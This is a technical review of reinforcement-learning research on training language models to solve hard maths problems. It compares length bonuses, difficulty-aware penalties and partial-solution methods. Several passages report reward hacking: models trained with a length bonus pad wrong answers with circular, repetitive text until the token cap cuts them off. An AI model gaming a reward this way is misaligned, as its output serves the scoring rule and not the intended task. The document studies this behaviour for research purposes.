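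*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* suggests where such gains usually fall, though its method rewards something else. It used half of the GRPO model's answers to sort problems by difficulty and the other half to measure accuracy, so that lucky or unlucky samples could not distort the comparison. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on problems that GRPO solved some of the time and by about 2 points on problems it had never solved. The paper's models also wrote longer answers, and it acknowledges that separating the method's effect from that of length would require a baseline of matched length or one trained for longer.

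DDPO needs the same kind of baseline, one with shorter answers. GRPO with only the upper bound would be a natural choice, since it would show how much accuracy comes from avoiding cut-off answers.

The results with DAPO give another reason to doubt that the bonus on unsolved problems is essential. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025) excludes groups in which all the answers are wrong or all are right. If Xia and colleagues kept that rule, the bonus had no effect on the DAPO model, and the 0.36-point gain came from other parts of DDPO. DAPO alone scored 66.53% with 4,920 tokens, close to the 66.79% and 5,494 tokens of GRPO with DDPO. Other differences between DAPO and GRPO may explain why DAPO does well, but it evidently reaches similar accuracy without learning from groups in which every answer is wrong.

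The gain is therefore decent evidence that adjusting length by difficulty can make training more efficient, but weak evidence that short failures were holding the models back. A direct test would be to train models using the full method with and without the bonus for all-wrong groups, several times each, then measure their accuracy over many attempts on problems the original model had never solved.

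## Training experiments that point to other causes

If models fail hard problems because they stop too soon, training them to write more should turn some failures into successes. DDPO's small gains over GRPO don't show whether this is true, because the method changes several things at once. Other researchers have rewarded only length, or have given the model the start of a solution without rewarding length.

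### Where length affects accuracy

He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K and MATH-500 question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the length of each answer with the average length of the right answers to the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions with a solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75, where accuracy peaked when an answer was about as long as the average right answer or slightly shorter. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easier questions and low on harder ones. Two small Gemma models and a distilled Llama model gave broadly similar curves, though some were clearer than others.

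The flat curve for hard questions is weaker evidence than it looks. A rise from 4% to 12% would triple the number of right answers but look small beside the changes on medium questions. The analysis also leaves out every question with fewer than three right answers in 64, because the reference length is set using right answers. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, the number of questions dropped equals the number the model never solved. On MATH-500, for example, the 4B model never solved 26 questions, and the analysis covers the other 474. The result therefore applies only to hard questions that the models sometimes solve.

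### Rewarding length and rewarding brevity

The training runs by He and colleagues are more relevant to unsolved problems. The researchers trained each model with two simple rewards, both of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One reward then adds L/6,144, where L is the length of the answer and 6,144 is the token cap in training, and the other subtracts it. Both rewards apply to groups in which every answer is wrong, where the length bonus has the same form as DDPO's.

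With the length bonus, answers grew quickly towards the cap at all three sizes. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions, those with a solve rate of at most 0.25 before training. The paper mentions no filter for this comparison, so these questions probably include unsolved ones. If short answers were the main obstacle, some of the unsolved questions should have become solvable.

The result is limited because the plots are coarse enough to hide a rise from 0% to 5% and the reward has an obvious flaw. A wrong answer that reaches the length cap earns a full point, almost as much as a short right answer, so the models could score well by writing until the software cut them off. Late in training, only about 35% of the 1.7B model's responses and 40% of the 8B model's contained a readable final answer, though accuracy among those responses was about the same as before. DDPO's upper bound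 on length is meant to prevent this kind of lengthening.

The extra text also became more repetitive. He and colleagues listed phrases that accompany circular reasoning and compared training steps 31–45 with steps 1–15. The share of sentences containing these phrases rose, and it tended to rise more on questions whose answers had lengthened more. In one response from late in training, a model used 5,193 tokens on a question that amounts to 6 + 6/2, and returned to the same calculation after suggesting that it might have misread the definition. The researchers chose the phrases by reading responses from unstable stretches of training, which makes a rise easier to find.

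The effect of the brevity reward varied with model size. The 4B model's answers shortened at first, but their average length later rose again because wrong answers stayed long while right ones kept shrinking. Fewer of its responses reached a readable answer, and He and colleagues conjecture that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution. The 8B model showed only a slight rebound, while the 1.7B model's answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps and became less accurate. On the hardest questions, brevity again made little difference to accuracy at any size, though this tells us little about unsolved problems, where accuracy was already zero and couldn't fall.

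### Letting right answers set the direction

He and colleagues used these results to design Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE). For each problem, CARE sorts the group's rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If the shorter half is more accurate, every rollout loses L/6,144 points, and if the longer half is more accurate, every rollout gains that amount. If the halves tie, length has no effect on the reward.

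If three of the four shortest rollouts in a group of eight are correct, but only one of the four longest is, a correct answer of 1,536 tokens receives 0.75 and one of 4,608 tokens receives 0.25. When every answer in a group is wrong, both halves have an accuracy of zero, so CARE applies no length pressure, whereas DDPO encourages longer answers most strongly in such groups. CARE also applies no length pressure when every answer is correct, so it shortens redundant answers to easy problems only through what the model learns from other groups.

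The signal is noisy on hard problems. If only one rollout in 16 is right, its length alone determines whether the model should write more or less. The researchers recomputed the rule from a random eight of the 16 rollouts. In cases where the full group favoured a direction, the eight gave the same one about 74% of the time. Agreement would be lower with a fresh group, because these eight were part of the original 16.

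The models trained on the MATH problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table averages results on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and HMMT 2026, a hard competition for secondary-school students. The last column gives the average gain when the researchers repeated the tests three times:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CARE | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, CARE | Gain in repeated tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
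| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.18% | 43.82% | 9,049 | 8,154 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.76% | 57.38% | 7,767 | 6,907 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.62% | 59.62% | 8,371 | 7,707 | 0.6 |

The 4B model's headline gain of 2.62 points shrinks to about 0.7 in repeated tests, which did not repeat the training. A gain of around one point, with answers about a tenth shorter, is similar to what DDPO achieved over GRPO.

On hard questions, those with a solve rate of at most 0.25 before training, CARE also beat GRPO in nine of 12 comparisons across the three models and four benchmarks. No one appears to have compared CARE and DDPO directly, and the two papers use different training data and caps. But CARE shows that a method can make modest progress on hard problems without making failed responses longer.

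### Length bonuses that seemed to help

An earlier experiment gives more support to rewarding length. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, trained conventional models with PPO and the reward

$$R = 0.8\,a - 0.2\,\frac{C}{L}$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in tokens and C is a constant. Longer answers lose less, whether or not they are right. They argue that early in training, when right answers are rare, the bonus gives the model something to learn from. It also offsets the KL penalty, which adds up over the tokens of a long answer.

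Llama-3.1-8B didn't start writing longer answers or show any visible search when it was rewarded only for correctness. When it also received a bonus for length, it began to backtrack, check its results and try other approaches. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer answers to mathematics problems without the bonus, but needed it to do so in coding. Whether a model needs the bonus therefore seems to depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

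In one printed example, the task is to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The Llama model trained on correctness alone missed several cases and answered 2/9. When trained with the bonus, it reached the right answer, 1/2, at step 7, then continued past step 20 to confirm it. The bonus may have helped the model list the cases properly, but the additional checking was redundant.

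The accuracy results provide less evidence about length. Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and the published comparison has no version trained on correctness alone. For the Llama model's accuracy test, Ye and colleagues replaced the length bonus with effort and creativity scores assigned by GPT-4o, after finding that models often exploited the bonus by repeating themselves.

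Xia and colleagues' models also started out writing thousands of tokens per problem, while a conventional model may never have learned to check its work. The bonus gives models that already write long answers less incentive to write more, because it grows more slowly as answers lengthen. Going from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises it ten times as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. Even if the bonus teaches a conventional model to start searching, it may not help a model that already searches and fails.

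### More room for hard problems

Some newer methods encourage longer responses to hard problems without rewarding wrong answers. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a length bonus to right answers on problems with a solve rate below 0.25 and a length penalty to right answers on problems with a solve rate above 0.75. Wrong answers earn zero at any length, so a group of rollouts that are all wrong provides no training signal. If two of 16 rollouts are right, the longest right answer can earn at most 1.1 points instead of 1. This bonus stays small because CODA doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

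Wu and colleagues write that rewarding the length of wrong answers made models produce more text without improving accuracy. CODA itself mostly saved tokens. Starting from Qwen3-8B, it averaged 65.6% accuracy, against 65.5% for GRPO, with answers 16% shorter. The saving came from easier problems, and on harder ones the 8B model wrote more than under GRPO. The 4B model, however, wrote 8% less than under GRPO on AIME problems, which are also hard.

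He and colleagues also tested DAST, a 2025 method that adjusts length penalties to each question's difficulty. At all three model sizes, its answers were longer and less accurate than GRPO's. The 4B model averaged 11,811 tokens and 44.09% accuracy, about 10 points below GRPO. Its AIME answers averaged about 14,000 tokens, so many of them must have hit the test cap of 16,384. The comparison is therefore better evidence that exceeding the cap lowers accuracy than it is evidence about whether hard problems need more reasoning.

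*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to avoid cutting complex reasoning too short, but its printed formula penalises length more on harder problems. An answer of 4,500 tokens loses 0.5 points on the easiest problems and 1.3 on the hardest. The method estimates difficulty mainly from the length of a language model's answer, with a small addition if the answer is wrong, so a problem that drew a short, wrong answer would count as fairly easy.

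### Starting from part of a solution

A different remedy gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish. In the version tested by Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, training works as follows:

1. Each problem comes with a reference solution, here one written by DeepSeek-R1. The software places the first part of it at the start of the model's answer.
2. The model writes the rest eight times, and a checker marks the final answers. Training updates only the tokens the model wrote, so the model doesn't learn to copy the reference text.
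3. Every ten steps, the software lengthens or shortens the supplied part to keep about half of all rollouts correct. Harder problems get somewhat more of the solution than easier ones.
4. Over the last fifth of training, the supplied part shrinks to nothing. All tests use the problem alone.

The target of one half gives the most contrast between right and wrong answers. Out of eight rollouts, four right ones give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, one gives 7, and zero give none.

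Beliaev trained on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and compared several methods at equal training compute. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with 1,000 similar problems held out for testing:

| Training method | Held-out hard problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 6.5% | 6,200 |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 10.1% | 7,900 |
| GRPO without the unsolved problems | 30.8% | 10.2% | 7,600 |
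| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% | 11.0% | 7,100 |
| Partial solutions of fixed lengths | 36.2% | 13.7% | 8,000 |
| Partial solutions of adjusted length | 48.2% | 17.2% | 4,400 |

Removing the unsolved problems from GRPO training made almost no difference, as expected if they provide no signal. Using partial solutions of adjusted length raised accuracy on the held-out problems by 18 points over GRPO. The gain was 22 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 points for one with 4 billion, so it may be even smaller for large models.

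Before training, the 1.7B model failed all 16 attempts on 67.2% of the held-out problems. After GRPO the share was 64.9%, and after training with partial solutions it was 43.7%. Its answers were then also little more than half as long as after GRPO. Some of the shortening could be a result of success, since right answers tend to be shorter. But the model clearly didn't need to write more to solve problems it had failed before.

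After training, the model solved about 22% of the problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before training, counting a problem as solved if it succeeded at least once in 16 unaided attempts. There is no corresponding figure for GRPO.

This is one study by an independent researcher, who has not released the training code or the data from individual steps. GRPO also had less information than the fine-tuned model, which used the reference solutions but gained only 3 points over GRPO.

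### Missing knowledge or missing length

The fine-tuning result suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain why the model fails on unsolved problems or why partial solutions help. If the model had needed only the facts in the reference solutions, learning from the complete solutions should have helped more. Training with partial solutions doesn't even teach the supplied text directly.

A better explanation may be that the model could sometimes get each part of a solution right, but almost never all of them in one attempt. Suppose it gets the first half right 5% of the time, and the second half 5% of the time once the first is right. It then solves the problem once in 400 attempts, and a group of eight rollouts is all wrong 98% of the time. If it practises the second half from a correct first half until it succeeds 60% of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to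 3%. About a fifth of groups will then contain a right answer, so ordinary training can take over.

Nothing in this example depends on the length of the failed attempts, so longer attempts aren't necessary for progress on unsolved problems. The results don't rule out that longer attempts could help, however, because a partial solution has several effects at once. It gives the model correct ideas, leaves it less work to do, and produces groups with both right and wrong answers.

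### All-wrong problems and test scores

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of GRPO at many points in training. The larger the share of problems with no right rollout, the lower the model's relative test score. The correlation was strong, at −0.86, but it does not by itself show that all-wrong groups hold models back.

The correlation would be expected even if all-wrong groups did no harm, because a better model gets every attempt wrong on fewer problems, whatever made it better. The scoring method could also strengthen the correlation. At each point, the researchers divided both variants' scores by the higher of the two, so the better variant always gets 1. If one variant was consistently ahead and also had fewer all-wrong problems, the data would form two clusters and the correlation would be high, even with no relationship inside either cluster.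 Successive points in one training run also resemble each other, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), provides a rough test of cause. It draws eight rollouts per problem and, if all eight are wrong, draws more, two at a time, until one is right or the shared budget runs out. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with only wrong rollouts was 26.1% under AERO and 33.6% under GRPO, but AERO's test score was only 0.5 points higher (34.5% against 34.0%), which could easily be chance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 17.8% under AERO and 24.4% under GRPO, and the test scores were 48.0% and 46.9%, a borderline result.

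AERO's main benefit was nearly halving the computation used in training. Reducing the number of all-wrong groups evidently didn't raise scores by much, though the test doesn't isolate that change, because AERO also discards many wrong rollouts from other groups.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the remaining groups with no correct answers a training signal that ignores length. After eight failures, AERO estimates the solve rate as (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.1 instead of 0, so each failure counts as slightly worse than expected and becomes less likely. Adding only this change to GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 31.8% to 32.2%. The small gain suggests that having some signal on unsolved problems is not enough, and that what the signal rewards may matter more.

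### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start several training runs from the same reasoning model, with the same problems, GRPO settings and token cap. The cap should be high enough that few answers reach it. The runs would differ only in what happens when every rollout in a group is wrong:

| Response to an all-wrong group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None, as in ordinary GRPO | Baseline |
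| A bonus for longer answers | Tests whether short attempts are the obstacle |
| The same bonus, given to randomly chosen answers | Shows whether any update of that strength has a similar effect |
| New rollouts from part of a reference solution | Tests whether the model lacks a correct start |
| New rollouts from part of the model's own failed attempt, cut to the same length | Shows whether extra text helps without correct ideas |

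Runs that draw new rollouts use more computation than the others. To match them, the other runs should draw the same number of extra rollouts, given only the problem. Each version would also need several training runs.

After researchers had checked the answer key, the main result would be the solve rate on held-out problems that the original model never solved. If the length bonus beats both the baseline and the random bonus, and the newly solved problems are ones where the model now writes more, that would support Xia and colleagues' account. If only the correct partial solutions help, the obstacle is more likely to be finding or completing a valid approach. If both remedies work but on different problems, both causes are real, and the experiment would show how common each is.

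A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. Researchers would therefore need hundreds of attempts per problem, both to select the unsolved problems and to measure the change.
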